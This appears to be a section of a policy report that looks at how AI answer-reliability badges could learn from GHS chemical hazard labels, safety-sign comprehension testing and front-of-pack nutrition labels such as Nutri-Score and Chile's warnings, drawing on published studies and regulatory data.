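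This study found that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, which the EBU and BBC describe in an accompanying toolkit as one that could materially mislead the user. The Interface policy brief quoted this headline figure as the share of answers that misrepresent the news. Only 20% of the answers had a significant problem with accuracy. A label based on the 45% would therefore combine false statements with missing context and bad links, and two assistants could get the same score for quite different faults.

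The BBC has repeated the test. The share of answers to the BBC with any significant issue fell from 51% in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. The second round is still the latest that the EBU cites. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported in July that the EBU was using the same 45% and 31% in its call for enforceable accountability. As of December 2026, those figures describe products from 18 months ago, and Google in particular may have fixed much of what the journalists found.

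### What could be compared now

Grounding is the indicator closest to being comparable across providers, and the evidence is strongest for news. Broadcasters' journalists asked four companies' assistants the same questions and judged the answers by the same criteria, without needing anything from the companies. They found a difference between the assistants large enough to matter to users. A regulator could make the test stricter by scoring false citations separately from missing ones and having two people judge a sample of the answers. The method should also suit statutes, official statistics and medicine leaflets, where the text is public and rarely changes, although the journalists didn't test it on these sources.

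Grounding suits other kinds of answer much less well. An assistant that suggests a diagnosis from a list of symptoms may combine a dozen sources with its own reasoning, so no single passage will support the conclusion. Code and arithmetic need testing rather than a citation. A dose copied from an outdated leaflet would get a perfect grounding score even though it may be wrong.

Confidence figures are comparable across providers at most for short factual questions with one agreed answer, and only if a regulator fixes the prompt, the method, the questions and the treatment of refusals. A model's confidence changes with the way the tester asks, whereas a laboratory can measure a solvent's toxicity against the same threshold whoever made it. For medicine and law, the best results from Steyvers and colleagues would support a rough order for checking answers, but not a shared "90%" badge. Wikipedia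 contradicted only five of the biography claims, and DeepSeek had given one of those at least 90% confidence. That is far too little evidence to set a threshold for long answers.

Any result would also apply only to one version of a model at one setting. If a provider changed the model, the prompt or the reasoning effort, the figure it displayed could be out of date the next day.

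## Chemical hazard labels and safety signs

Chemicals should be easier to label consistently than AI answers, whose reliability can change when a provider updates a prompt. Even so, countries took decades to agree on chemical labels. The United Nations' Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) gives them common symbols and thresholds for using them. Many workers still misread some of the symbols, and one large European inspection found incorrect labels on a third of the products.

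### How the common system came about

In 1955 a committee of the International Labour Organization (ILO) proposed symbols for different kinds of chemical hazard (Boelhouwer, Davis and colleagues, *Comprehension of hazard communication*, 2013). The flame, the exploding bomb and the skull and crossbones on today's labels began with the ILO.

Countries used the same hazard symbols but set their own thresholds, so their labels still differed. In *Analysis of the Comprehensibility of Chemical Hazard Communication Tools*, Ta, Mokhtar and colleagues (2010) note that one country could label a chemical "flammable" while another labelled it "very flammable". Two AI assistants would create the same confusion if one showed a "high confidence" badge from 70% and the other from 95%.

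At the UN's environment conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, governments agreed to develop a harmonised system by 2000, "if feasible". A UN committee of experts adopted the GHS in 2002, and the UN's Economic and Social Council endorsed it in July 2003. By then, international bodies had set 2008 as the target for worldwide use. When Ta and colleagues wrote, after that date, no country had declared that it had fully implemented the system.

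The delay is partly a result of the GHS's legal status. As Kättström, Beronius and colleagues explain in *Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification* (2024), the GHS is a non-binding agreement, so it has no force until a country writes it into law, and each country can choose which parts to adopt. The European Union adopted it through a 2008 regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP). The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) followed in 2012 and gave companies until 2015 to comply. OSHA had estimated that American workplaces used more than 945,000 hazardous chemical products, so many labels had to change.

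Countries can choose which parts of the system to adopt, and this has led to differences between them. Korea left out the mildest category of acute toxicity. Slides from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA, 2025) show that the EU omits it too, along with two of the three categories for immediate danger to aquatic life.

The EU has also added hazard classes that the GHS lacks, for substances that disrupt hormones and for substances that persist in the environment and either build up in living things or spread through water. These classes began to apply to new substances in May 2025. According to Kättström, Beronius and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the new hazard classes in the CLP regulation*, the old classes were an inefficient way to inform buyers of these dangers. That is a good reason to depart from the common system, but doing so means that the same drum can now need different labels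 in Rotterdam and Houston.

### From a lethal dose to a label

A GHS label identifies the product and its supplier. It has one or more pictograms, which are black symbols in a red diamond, and a signal word, either "Danger" or, for less severe hazards, "Warning". Hazard statements describe the harm, such as "Toxic if swallowed", and precautionary statements give instructions, such as "Wash hands thoroughly after handling". In workplaces, a safety data sheet with 16 sections gives the details.

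The maker doesn't choose these words freely. For acute poisoning, the label depends on the median lethal dose, which is the amount, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that kills half the animals in a test. *Leveraging heterogeneous data from GHS toxicity annotations, molecular and protein target descriptors* (Allen, Mervin and colleagues, 2019) describes five categories for each route into the body. The first four categories for swallowing are as follows.

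| Lethal dose (mg/kg) | Category | Pictogram | Signal word | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 1 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| Over 5, up to 50 | 2 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| Over 50, up to 300 | 3 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| Over 300, up to 2,000 | 4 | Exclamation mark | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |

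Category 5 runs from 2,000 to 5,000 and has no pictogram.

Suppose a laboratory finds that a pesticide has a lethal dose of 250 mg/kg. That puts it in category 3, so the label must show the skull, the word "Danger" and "Toxic if swallowed". Any company that accepts that figure must print the same label. Fixed categories hide some differences. Substances at 60 and 290 mg/kg share a label, although the first is nearly five times as poisonous. The categories also exaggerate small differences near a boundary, so a substance at 290 gets the skull and one at 310 gets the exclamation mark, although they are almost equally poisonous.

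Most products people buy are mixtures, and the maker can usually calculate a mixture's lethal dose from its ingredients:

100 / *T* = Σ (*C*ᵢ / *T*ᵢ)

Here *T* is the lethal dose of the mixture, *C*ᵢ is the percentage of ingredient *i*, and *T*ᵢ is that ingredient's lethal dose. If the pesticide makes up 25% of a spray and the rest is water, the spray's lethal dose is 1,000 mg/kg, so its label carries the exclamation mark. At 10%, the lethal dose is 2,500 mg/kg, so the spray falls in category 5 and has no pictogram for poisoning. The EU doesn't use category 5, so the spray would need no warning about swallowing there.

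### Hazard and risk

A chemical label states the hazard, which *Interested consumers' awareness of harmful chemicals in everyday products* (Hartmann and Klaschka, 2017) defines as "a possible source of danger". Risk also depends on exposure. Drain cleaner has the same label whether it is in a locked cupboard or on the floor beside a toddler, but the toddler is at risk only when it is on the floor.

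A hazard pictogram is therefore much closer to a risk indicator on an AI answer, which marks how much harm an error could do, than to a confidence indicator. The skull doesn't show how likely anyone is to be poisoned. People who cite chemical labels as a model for a shared "90% confident" badge are citing a system that doesn't estimate probabilities.

The missing probability matters less for chemicals because the categories have other uses. Kättström and colleagues found 20 EU laws that attach duties to CLP's categories, although CLP itself bans nothing. Nineteen of these laws apply to substances that can cause cancer, genetic damage or harm to reproduction, and seven of those prohibit some use or exposure. The toy safety law, for example, bars such substances from toys, so a child benefits from the classification even if no parent reads a label. For chemicals, the same categories support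 both disclosure and the stronger protection that Ben-Shahar and Schneider feared disclosure would replace.

People can also misread the absence of a label. Hartmann and Klaschka surveyed 1,030 people in German. Nearly all were interested in harmful chemicals and 69% had a university degree, yet many assumed that a product with no hazard pictogram contained no harmful substances. But the EU doesn't require the pictograms on cosmetics, food, medicines, or manufactured articles such as textiles and electronics. An assistant that flagged medical questions but not legal ones could easily mislead its users in the same way.

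### How testers decide whether a sign works

Unlike the GHS, the standards for safety signs on walls and machines include a pass mark for comprehension. ISO 3864, from the International Organization for Standardization, sets the colours and shapes. It uses yellow triangles for warnings, blue circles for instructions, red circles with a diagonal bar for prohibitions, and green for safety equipment and escape routes. ISO 7010 catalogues individual signs, including the running figure that marks an emergency exit. ISO 9186 sets out how to test a symbol. In its comprehension test, researchers show people the symbol and ask what they think it means, and judges mark the replies right or wrong.

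ISO 3864 sets a minimum of 67% correct answers. The American standard, ANSI Z535.3, sets a minimum of 85% and also limits "critical confusions" to 5%. A critical confusion is a reading that would lead someone to do the opposite of the intended action. The standard's example, which Bagagiolo, Vigoroso and colleagues quote in *Conveying Safety Messages on Agricultural Machinery* (2019), is reading "no fires allowed" as "fires allowed here".

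The limit on reversed readings can reject a sign that most people understand. Suppose 100 people look at a new "no fires" sign. Ninety read it correctly, eight think it marks a place for fires, and two don't know what it means. The sign meets the 85% comprehension threshold but fails because eight people reversed its meaning. A second design would pass if 86 people understood it, two reversed it and 12 couldn't interpret it. Reversing the meaning is more dangerous than not understanding it, because someone who doesn't understand the sign may ask a colleague before lighting a fire.

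### Whether workers understand the chemical symbols

Two studies of the GHS symbols appear to contradict each other, mostly because they used different pass marks. Ta and colleagues tested 150 people at 25 Malaysian companies and concluded that almost all the symbols passed at the 67% mark. Mehrifar, Ramezanifar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards*, tested 68 cleaners at four Tehran hospitals and concluded that nine of eleven signs failed at the 85% mark. The nine GHS symbols scored as follows.

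| Symbol | Correct, Malaysia | Correct, Tehran |
|---|---|---|
| Flammable (flame) | 99% | 88% |
| Toxic (skull and crossbones) | 95% | 78% |
| Harmful to the environment | 78% | 88% |
| Corrosive | 77% | 78% |
| Serious health hazard | 76% | 68% |
| Harmful or irritant (exclamation mark) | 73% | 25% |
| Explosive | 69% | 71% |
| Oxidising (flame over circle) | 28% | 51% |
| Gas under pressure | 27% | 38% |

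With a pass mark of 85%, two of the nine symbols pass in each country. With a pass mark of 67%, seven pass in Malaysia and six in Tehran. The Tehran researchers also tested the signs for biological and radioactive hazards, and the radioactive sign would also have passed at 67%.

The difference in methods should have favoured Tehran. The Malaysian interviewers asked people to explain each symbol in their own words. In Tehran, the cleaners saw the meaning printed beside the symbol and chose "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I do not know", which may measure familiarity as much as understanding. Small samples also make the pass results fragile. The health hazard symbol reached 67.6% in Tehran, and one fewer correct answer among the 68 cleaners would have put it below the pass mark.

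Some of the low scores are worrying in practice. Almost half of the Malaysian respondents thought the flame over a circle meant the same as the plain flame. The flame over a circle marks oxidisers, which can make other materials burn more fiercely, so a storekeeper who confuses the two symbols might put an oxidiser on the same shelf as petrol. In Tehran, only a quarter of respondents recognised the exclamation mark as a sign of skin irritation, although cleaners handle irritant products every day.

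Results from South Africa are poorer still. In *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall*, Sathar, Dalvie and Rother (2016) describe a study in which workers exposed to chemicals understood only three of twelve symbols more than half the time: the skull (81%), the flame (61%) and the exploding bomb (54%). Elsewhere the review reports 98% for the skull and 93% for the flame among the same workers, so the exact scores are uncertain, but both sets of scores show large differences between symbols.

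The review also covers Rother's study of 115 farmworkers in the Western Cape, who saw ten pesticide pictograms from the UN's food agency. They understood only one, "wear gloves", more than half the time, and many interpreted the others through their own culture and surroundings. Boelhouwer and colleagues report that Rother objected that the UN had adopted the GHS pictograms without piloting them.

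All these researchers tested how people interpreted the symbols alone, but real labels also have words. Boelhouwer and colleagues ran two experiments in the United States to see whether adding pictograms to the text helped. In the first, 88 students and 45 safety professionals answered questions about two chemicals using the chemicals' data sheets. Each person had one sheet with pictograms and text and one with text only. The professionals got 86% right and the students 67%.

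Pictograms improved people's answers about physical hazards such as fire, but not about health effects. The researchers suggest that this is because some symbols have more meanings than others. The flame always means that something can catch fire, while the health hazard symbol, a human torso with a starburst on the chest, can mean cancer, genetic damage, infertility, breathing allergies or organ damage. Even with the data sheets available, people correctly answered whether a chemical might cause cancer only 49% of the time.

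In the second experiment, 128 people, including 21 workers, read labels for 12 chemicals. Those who could look back at the label got about 90% right, whether they were students, workers or professionals, and the hazard pictograms made no significant difference to their scores. People who had to answer from memory averaged about 80%, and the pictograms helped them. That is useful for a worker who reads the label on a drum in the storeroom and uses the contents somewhere else.

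The hazard pictograms also made people rate the chemicals as slightly less dangerous, which the researchers hadn't expected. The rating was 5.2 on a seven-point scale with the pictograms and 5.4 without them. Pictures of protective equipment, such as gloves and goggles, raised the rating from 5.1 to 5.4. Both effects were small, and all the labels said "Danger", but the American rule requires the hazard pictograms and not the pictures of equipment. Regulators might have chosen differently if they had tested both kinds first.

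### What training adds

Employers can teach workers what the symbols mean, and in some experiments such training has helped a great deal. Sathar and colleagues describe an American study from 2003 in which participants learned a symbol's name, a sentence about it and a story of an accident it might have prevented. Afterwards, people aged 18 to 35 got 88% right and those aged 50 to 67 got 68%. A similar study in 2008 also found an improvement, but both age groups still got fewer than half of the answers right.

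In Malaysia, people who knew about the national labelling rules averaged 6.6 out of 9, compared with 5.6 for those who didn't. Graduates averaged 7.2, and people who had stopped at secondary school averaged 5.6. Managers also scored higher, and education, rank and knowledge of the rules probably go together, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of training. Malaysia's older danger symbols looked like the GHS ones but had the meaning printed inside, so some workers had probably learned the pictures from the words.

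Bagagiolo and colleagues showed four standard signs for farm machinery to 37 men from India, Pakistan and Romania who worked on livestock farms in north-western Italy. All of them had passed an Italian test and attended compulsory safety training that explained how to read pictorial signs. An interpreter helped when they had trouble with a question.

Every man knew that the triangle with an exclamation mark meant danger, but far fewer could explain the picture below it. Comprehension scores were 78% for the sign about a tractor overturning, 41% for blades that can sever a foot, 30% for consulting the manual, and 16% for getting caught in a rotating shaft. None of the four reached 85%, and only two men understood them all. No Pakistani worker understood the shaft sign.

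Italian farmers had scored between 84% and 94% on the same four signs in an earlier study. The migrant sample was small, with only eight Romanians, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone. A sign can nearly meet the standard with local people and fall far short of it with the workers who are more likely to have accidents. Everyone understood the general warning, but they often didn't understand the specific advice.

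### Whether the labels prevent injuries

Comprehension matters because it might prevent injuries, but the evidence on injuries consists largely of projections. OSHA justified its 2012 rule partly with a forecast of the deaths and injuries the rule would prevent. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), prepared for a revision of CLP, calculates possible health benefits. When the Commission's own scrutiny board asked it to clarify how labels affect consumers, the Commission replied that it could offer only a "guestestimate". Its desk research had not identified an effect of CLP on consumer behaviour.

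A true effect would be hard to detect. Cancer from a solvent may appear decades after exposure, and employers usually introduce new labels together with new data sheets and training. Many recorded accidents also don't involve chemicals. Mehrifar and colleagues cite Iranian figures in which dangerous chemicals caused 64 of 9,886 work accidents. If better labels had prevented a quarter of those 64, the total would have fallen by 16, which an analyst could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

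Studies of behaviour are not very encouraging either. Boelhouwer and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment in which adding symbols to written warnings didn't make people more likely to comply. They didn't test behaviour themselves, and they say their findings may therefore be of limited practical use. After 20 years of the GHS, its supporters can show that people understand some symbols well, but not how many injuries it has prevented.

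### Makers who classify their own products

Under CLP, a manufacturer or importer normally decides which categories its substance falls in (self-classification) and reports the result to ECHA. The EU can instead set a classification that binds everyone. A national authority usually proposes it, ECHA's scientific committee reviews the evidence, and the European Commission decides. Kättström and colleagues report that the EU adopted binding classifications for 48 substances in 2020, and that each took six or seven years.

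Companies often classify the same substance differently. ECHA (2012) noted that some had done so when it opened its inventory of classifications to the public. A year later, ECHA (2013) expected the entries for each substance to converge "on one or few". They don't seem to have converged. DGUV's *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports that most substances now have numerous different classifications and that ECHA doesn't verify them.

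Some of these differences are legitimate. One factory's product may contain a toxic impurity that another's doesn't, or one company may sell a fine powder and another solid blocks. Other differences come from companies that lack data or make mistakes, and a reader of the inventory usually can't tell which explanation applies. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority says on its page *C&L Inventory* that companies should make every effort to agree. A draft before the Council of the EU in 2023 went further by asking a company to explain any departure from the most severe classification in the inventory.

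ECHA also has to decide which of the conflicting entries to show the public. Allen and colleagues report that it displays a hazard on its website only if at least 10% of the notifications for that substance include it. If 15 of the 200 companies that notify a substance call it toxic, the website does not show that hazard. The threshold filters out stray errors, but it would also hide the warning if those 15 were the only companies with good data.

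Inspectors find errors on the finished labels too. According to ECHA's *44 % of hazardous mixtures not compliant with classification and labelling obligations* (2019), inspectors in 29 countries checked 3,391 products such as cleaning fluids, paints and glues. Of these, 44% broke the rules in some way, 33% had incorrect labels and 17% had the wrong classification. Even if every misclassified product was also mislabelled, the makers of nearly half the mislabelled products had classified the hazard correctly but not described it properly on the label.

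These percentages may overstate the problem in the wider market. ECHA's *Forum REF-6 Project Report* (2019) warns that inspectors chose companies and substances relevant to the project, and that the results aren't necessarily representative. Still, companies hadn't applied the binding EU classification for 9% of the checked substances that had one, so an official classification doesn't guarantee a correct label.

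More recent checks have found similar failings in a related duty. European companies must tell poison centres what is in their hazardous mixtures, so that a doctor can look up what a child has swallowed. Indian Chemical News' *One in 5 hazardous mixtures not reported to Poison Centres* (2026) reports that companies hadn't told the centres about 19% of the 1,597 mixtures inspectors examined in 18 countries. CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Pilot Project Report on PCN Enforcement* adds that 15% of the labels lacked the code that identifies the formula. A new EU-wide inspection of labels is under way this year, according to HSA, and should show whether companies have improved since 2019.

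### What an AI label could borrow

The comprehension test is the easiest part to copy. Before requiring a badge, a regulator could show it to people who had never seen it, ask what it meant, and reject any design that fewer than 85% understood or that led more than 5% to a critical confusion. The most obvious critical confusion for an AI badge would be thinking that "high confidence" means somebody has already checked the answer, because a user who believes this won't check it. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed believed this. Eight people are far too few for a test, but the same rate in a full test would be well over the 5% limit.

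The test would need to include people who read the assistant's language poorly, because the Italian farmworkers scored far below local farmers. Symbols with a single meaning would probably do better on it. Gemini's old orange highlight had two very different meanings, a weakness it shared with the health hazard pictogram, which covers a long list of diseases.

Training people to read AI indicators would be harder than training them to read chemical labels. An employer can send 50 workers on a course, but no one can do the same for the hundreds of millions of people who ask chatbots about their health. An AI symbol would have to be clear the first time someone sees it, or appear beside words that explain it. People who see it often might learn what it means, but they might also start to ignore it.

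Fixed thresholds are also worth copying. The lethal-dose table is a good model because each category depends on a number that another laboratory can measure. But the European inventory shows how much disagreement remains even with published thresholds and a measurable physical property. AI providers would also have to agree on the questions, the prompt and how to extract a confidence figure.

The biggest difference between chemicals and AI models is that a pure substance stays the same. A lethal dose measured properly in 1990 is still valid, while a test of a model's confidence may be out of date after the next update. If regulators spent six years on an official rating for each assistant, as the EU does for a substance, they would finish long after the provider had withdrawn the model. Regulators would have to let providers classify their own systems and then check samples themselves, the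 same arrangement that left a third of inspected chemical products with incorrect labels.

The stakes of a question are much more stable. A wrong answer about whether to stop taking a blood thinner is dangerous whichever model or version gives it. A regulator could therefore publish a list of high-stakes topics, much as the GHS lists hazards, and require the same risk indicator on all of them. Providers' software would sometimes fail to recognise these topics, but an inspector could find those failures by sending every assistant the same thousand questions and counting the missing warnings.

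## Nutrition labels on the front of packs

Food labels offer better evidence than chemical labels on whether warnings change what people do. Researchers have randomly assigned thousands of people to see different food labels, mostly in online experiments and once in real supermarkets. The labels help people recognise healthier food, but they change purchases much less in a real shop than in an experiment. Some of the benefit comes from manufacturers who change their recipes.

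### The main designs

Most packaged food in Europe and the United States already has a table of nutrition figures, usually on the back. Front labels are for shoppers who look at a shelf for a few seconds. Most are interpretive, meaning they give a judgement, such as a colour, a grade or the word "high", and not just a figure.

| Label | Where | What the shopper sees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | UK and Ireland | Red, amber or green for each of fat, saturated fat, sugars and salt | Voluntary |
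| Nutri-Score | France and several other European countries | One grade, from a green A to a red E | Voluntary |
| Health Star Rating | Australia and New Zealand | Half a star to five stars | Launched as voluntary in 2014 |
| "High in" warnings | Chile, with similar labels elsewhere in Latin America | A black octagon for each limit exceeded (sugar, saturated fat, sodium, calories) | Compulsory |
| Nutrition Info box | United States | "Low", "Med" or "High" for saturated fat, sodium and added sugars | Proposed |

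*Beyond Nutri-Score* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026) describes several other front-of-pack labels in Europe. The Nordic Keyhole and Finland's Heart symbol endorse healthier products. Italy's NutrInform Battery shows how much fat, sugar, salt and energy a serving contains, and what share of the recommended daily intake that is, without colours or a grade. Italy created it in 2020 because it considers Nutri-Score unfair to traditional Italian foods. Several studies have found that shoppers understand Nutri-Score better than NutrInform.

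These labels can rate the same food differently. Suppose a breakfast cereal contains 20 g of added sugar per 100 g, and a serving is 40 g. The British label would be amber, because red applies only above 22.5 g per 100 g. The American box would read "Med", because a serving has 8 g, or 16% of the recommended daily limit, and "High" starts at 20%. In Chile, the cereal would get a black octagon, because the limit there is 10 g per 100 g. The GHS was designed to solve the same problem for chemicals.

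Nutri-Score and the Health Star Rating combine several measures into one rating. Sugar, saturated fat, salt and calories count against a product, while fibre, protein, fruit and vegetables count in its favour. This makes two soups easy to compare, but a man with high blood pressure can't tell from a Nutri-Score of B whether a soup is salty. Chile's octagons would warn him about very salty soups, but wouldn't help him choose between two that both exceed the limit. Designers of an AI badge would also have to choose between a combined grade and separate warnings. If they merged confidence and grounding into one grade, a reader couldn't tell from a middling grade whether the system was unsure or had no source.

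### The American and European plans in late 2026

The American label is still a proposal. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed requiring the Nutrition Info box on most foods that carry the standard nutrition table (FDA, 2025). A final rule was on the federal agenda for the rest of 2026, according to *Summer So Far* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Meanwhile, the government has been working on a federal definition of ultra-processed food. Crawford (2026) reports in *Kennedy signals new course for food labels as FDA nears definition* that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said in June that the definition could bring major changes to front-of-pack labels. The government has now released it, but only as a draft for research. When asked about labelling at the press conference, Kennedy replied that there was already a proposed rule. In *New Federal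 Definition of Ultra-processed Foods*, the former FDA official Mayne (2026) wrote on 3 December that finalising that rule should be a top priority, and that she knew of no reason why it had to wait for the definition. She also expects a compulsory "ultra-processed" label to face a free-speech challenge.

Even if the FDA finished the rule this month, large companies would have three years from its effective date to comply, and small companies would have four. Shoppers might not see the box on every shelf until 2030 or later.

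The European Union has not introduced the compulsory nutrition label it planned. The European Commission announced the EU-wide label in 2020 to improve shoppers' understanding and encourage companies to change their recipes, according to the European Parliament's *Proposal for a harmonised mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling*. By March 2025, the Commission would not give an update on the plan, and its new strategy for food and farming didn't mention it, Food Manufacture's *EU Nutri-Score plans on the brink of collapse* (2025) reports. The campaign group foodwatch, which has been asking since 2023 for documents that would explain the change, announced in *Why did Nutri-Score vanish from the agenda?* that it was taking the Commission to court to get them. Bambridge-Sutton concluded in August 2026 that a single label looked increasingly unlikely.

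France has come very close to acting alone. Kennedy (2026), an opponent of the label, reports in *France's ill-advised Nutri-Score revival risks adding to Europe's agricultural woes* that a petition for a compulsory Nutri-Score passed 100,000 signatures in September and that a parliamentary committee approved it on 7 October. On 22 October, the National Assembly rejected the requirement by 63 votes to 62, having rejected a similar text by 120 to 117 in December 2025. ExpectPatient's *Ont-ils voté ce qu'ils ont dit ?*, an analysis by a supporter of the label, found that only 28 of the 148 deputies who had signed the October amendments took part in the vote.

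The dairy company Lactalis has brought a legal challenge against Nutri-Score in France, even though the scheme is voluntary. The country's highest administrative court has referred the case to the EU's top court, as Harvey (2026) reports in *Lactalis’ challenge to Nutri-Score to go before top EU court*.

The EU agreed on thresholds for labelling poisons but not on a front-of-pack nutrition grade for foods such as cheese. One reason may be that a low grade costs particular companies and regions money, while almost nobody campaigns against skull symbols on pesticides. A common reliability grade for AI would probably meet the same kind of opposition as the nutrition grade, since any threshold would make some providers look worse than others.

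### What people understand and choose in experiments

The broadest evidence is a 2024 review of 221 articles, which found that front labels probably help people understand how healthy a food is and probably lead to healthier choices and purchases. The reviewers rated the certainty of each finding as moderate, meaning the true effect is likely to be close to the estimate but could be substantially different. Interpretive labels, such as grades or stars, had larger effects than plain figures. The studies differed on which interpretive label worked best, so a regulator could use the review to reject a row of numbers, but not to choose between grades and stars.

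Two large American trials have since compared the FDA's design with its rivals. In *Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases*, Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had 5,636 adults shop in a large simulated online grocery store. Each person saw one of six labelling systems:

- positive labels only, which show only a food's good points
- Nutrition Info labels similar to the FDA's
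- Nutrition Info labels plus positive ones
- "High In" labels, which flag only the nutrients a food has too much of
- "High In" labels plus positive ones
- spectrum labels, which rate foods from least to most healthy, as Nutri-Score does

The researchers scored each person's purchases from 0 to 100, with higher scores for healthier food. People who saw spectrum labels scored 2.4 points higher than those who saw positive labels only. The margin of error runs from 1.7 to 3.2 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. The other four systems, including the FDA's design, made no detectable difference compared with positive labels. Their estimates ranged from 0.04 points worse to 0.54 points better.

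Lemmon, Grummon and colleagues (2026) ran a larger online trial in April 2025, with 13,929 adults in the final analysis. Some saw no front label, and the others saw either the FDA's design, which includes the percentage of the daily limit, or one of three alternatives. The first alternative dropped the percentages and put "High" in red. The second listed all the excessive nutrients in a single "High In" label, and the third gave each excessive nutrient its own label, as many Latin American countries do.

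All four designs improved understanding compared with no label. The red version was better than the FDA's label at helping people identify the healthiest and least healthy products. Separate warnings were also better than the FDA's label at helping people identify the least healthy products, and were the best design for steering people away from foods high in sugar, salt or saturated fat. *An Online Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Front-of-package Nutrient Labels on Consumer Understanding* reports that people answered fastest with separate warnings and slowest with the FDA's label.

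People also rated unhealthy products as healthier when they saw either version of the Nutrition Info box than when they saw separate warnings. This may be because the box can include reassuring words. A sugary drink, for example, would be marked "Low" for saturated fat and sodium, and "High" only for added sugars. An AI answer marked "source found", "high confidence" and "medical topic" could have a similar effect.

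Warnings did not improve purchases in one of these trials but reduced unhealthy choices in the other. These findings may not conflict, because the researchers compared warnings with different things and measured different outcomes. Lemmon and colleagues' control group saw no front label, while Grummon's saw positive labels. A warning might persuade someone to swap a very salty soup for one just under the limit, which counts as a success if the goal is to avoid flagged foods but hardly changes the average healthfulness of a basket. Lemmon and colleagues didn't test a spectrum label, so their trial can't show whether separate warnings would have worked better.

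The FDA had chosen its design partly because, in its own research, the box improved understanding more than the alternatives did. That test is close to the comprehension test for safety signs. But in Grummon's trial, people who understood the box didn't buy healthier food. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it tested only whether people understood a badge. It would also need to test whether they then accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones.

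### What happens in real shops

Nesta, a British innovation charity, says it is a known issue that laboratory studies of front labels find bigger effects than real-world studies. People in an online experiment have little to look at except the products and labels, and they often suspect what the researchers want to know. In a supermarket, price, habit and what their children will eat also affect what they choose. When Nesta looked for a trial it could use to predict the effect of front labels on calories, only one trial in the review it chose had tested labels on packaged food in real shops.

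That trial took place in French supermarkets from 26 September to 4 December 2016, before France adopted Nutri-Score. Dubois and colleagues put four different labels on food in 40 supermarkets and left 20 others without them (*Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, 2021). The supermarkets included some with richer customers and some with poorer ones. The labels' effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies.

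Nutri-Score did best of the four labels. It raised purchases of the healthiest third of products by 14%, but had no effect on purchases of the rest. Overall, the nutritional quality of the labelled food that people bought improved by about 2.5%. Good grades seem to have attracted shoppers more than bad grades put them off, which is worrying if a "low confidence" badge is meant to stop people from using an AI answer.

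Two of the four labels showed calories, and for these Nesta converts the pooled effect into 27 fewer kilocalories a day per adult, less than the energy in two teaspoons of sugar. The plausible range is 0 to 54. The estimate also depends on people making the same small reduction at all three meals every day, which a ten-week trial of some of the food in a shop can't show.

Cochrane's *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food* gives a firmer estimate for plain calorie labels, most of them on menus. Across 16 randomised studies with 9,850 people, the labels slightly reduced the energy in the food people selected, by an average of 11 kilocalories for a 600-kilocalorie meal. The reviewers rate this as high-certainty evidence. If you picked one person who had seen the labels and one who hadn't, the first would have the lower-calorie meal about 52 times in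 100, compared with 50 if the labels had no effect.

The reviewers think even this could matter for public health if enough people see the labels. A small effect over millions of meals is worth having if the label is cheap. The reviewers also found a larger fall of 35 kilocalories in what people ate, but their certainty in this result is low because most of those studies were short and took place in laboratories.

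The factor of 17 should not be applied directly to AI badges, because someone reading a chatbot's answer is looking at the screen and isn't comparing 30 jars while pushing a trolley. But people in experiments on AI labels also know they are in a study and usually have nothing else to do, so the benefit in ordinary use could well be smaller than the experiments suggest.

### Chile's warnings and the manufacturers' response

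Chile is a different kind of test because its labels are compulsory and nationwide. Since June 2016, packaged foods that exceed the legal limits have had to carry black octagons. The government tightened the limits in 2018 and 2019, lowering the sugar limit for solid food from 22.5 g per 100 g to 15 g and then 10 g.

Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, estimate that the law reduced sugar and calorie intake by 7% to 9% in its early years. Shoppers moved from products with warnings to similar products without them, mainly where they had wrongly believed that the product with the warning was healthy. People already know that a chocolate bar is unhealthy, but a warning on granola may surprise them. The finding suggests that warnings on AI outputs would do the most good on answers that look trustworthy but aren't. These are also the answers whose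 faults are least likely to show in the model's own confidence.

Barahona and his co-authors found that manufacturers also reformulated many products, and that an unusual number ended up just below the legal limits, a pattern economists call "bunching". If the limit is 22.5 g of sugar per 100 g, the maker of a cereal with 24 g can avoid the warning by removing 2 g, while the maker of a chocolate spread with 50 g could remove 10 g and still have to print it. A single threshold therefore gives companies a strong reason to improve products just above it, but almost no reason to improve those far above it. Companies can also replace sugar with sweeteners, which Chile's warnings don't cover.

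It is hard to credit the labels with the whole change in Chile, because the same law restricted advertising to children and banned the sale of flagged foods in schools. But there is similar evidence from other countries. *Systematic review of impact of mandatory front-of-package nutrition labeling*, by Moreno-Mattar, Gutiérrez-Zamora and colleagues, found seven studies of compulsory labels, from Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Mexico. These link the octagons to better understanding and to people choosing or buying food high in sugar, sodium or saturated fat less often. The review found little evidence about long-term health.

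### Why the effect on producers may matter more

A label can help people who never read it if it leads the manufacturer to change the product. Suppose 1,000 people buy a cereal with 25 g of sugar per 100 g. If a warning persuades 50 of them to switch to a cereal with 15 g, the average sugar content across all 1,000 people's cereal falls by 0.5 g. If the manufacturer instead cuts the sugar to 22 g to avoid the warning, the average falls by 3 g. The recipe change also reaches shoppers who are in a hurry or can't read the label, and children who didn't choose the cereal.

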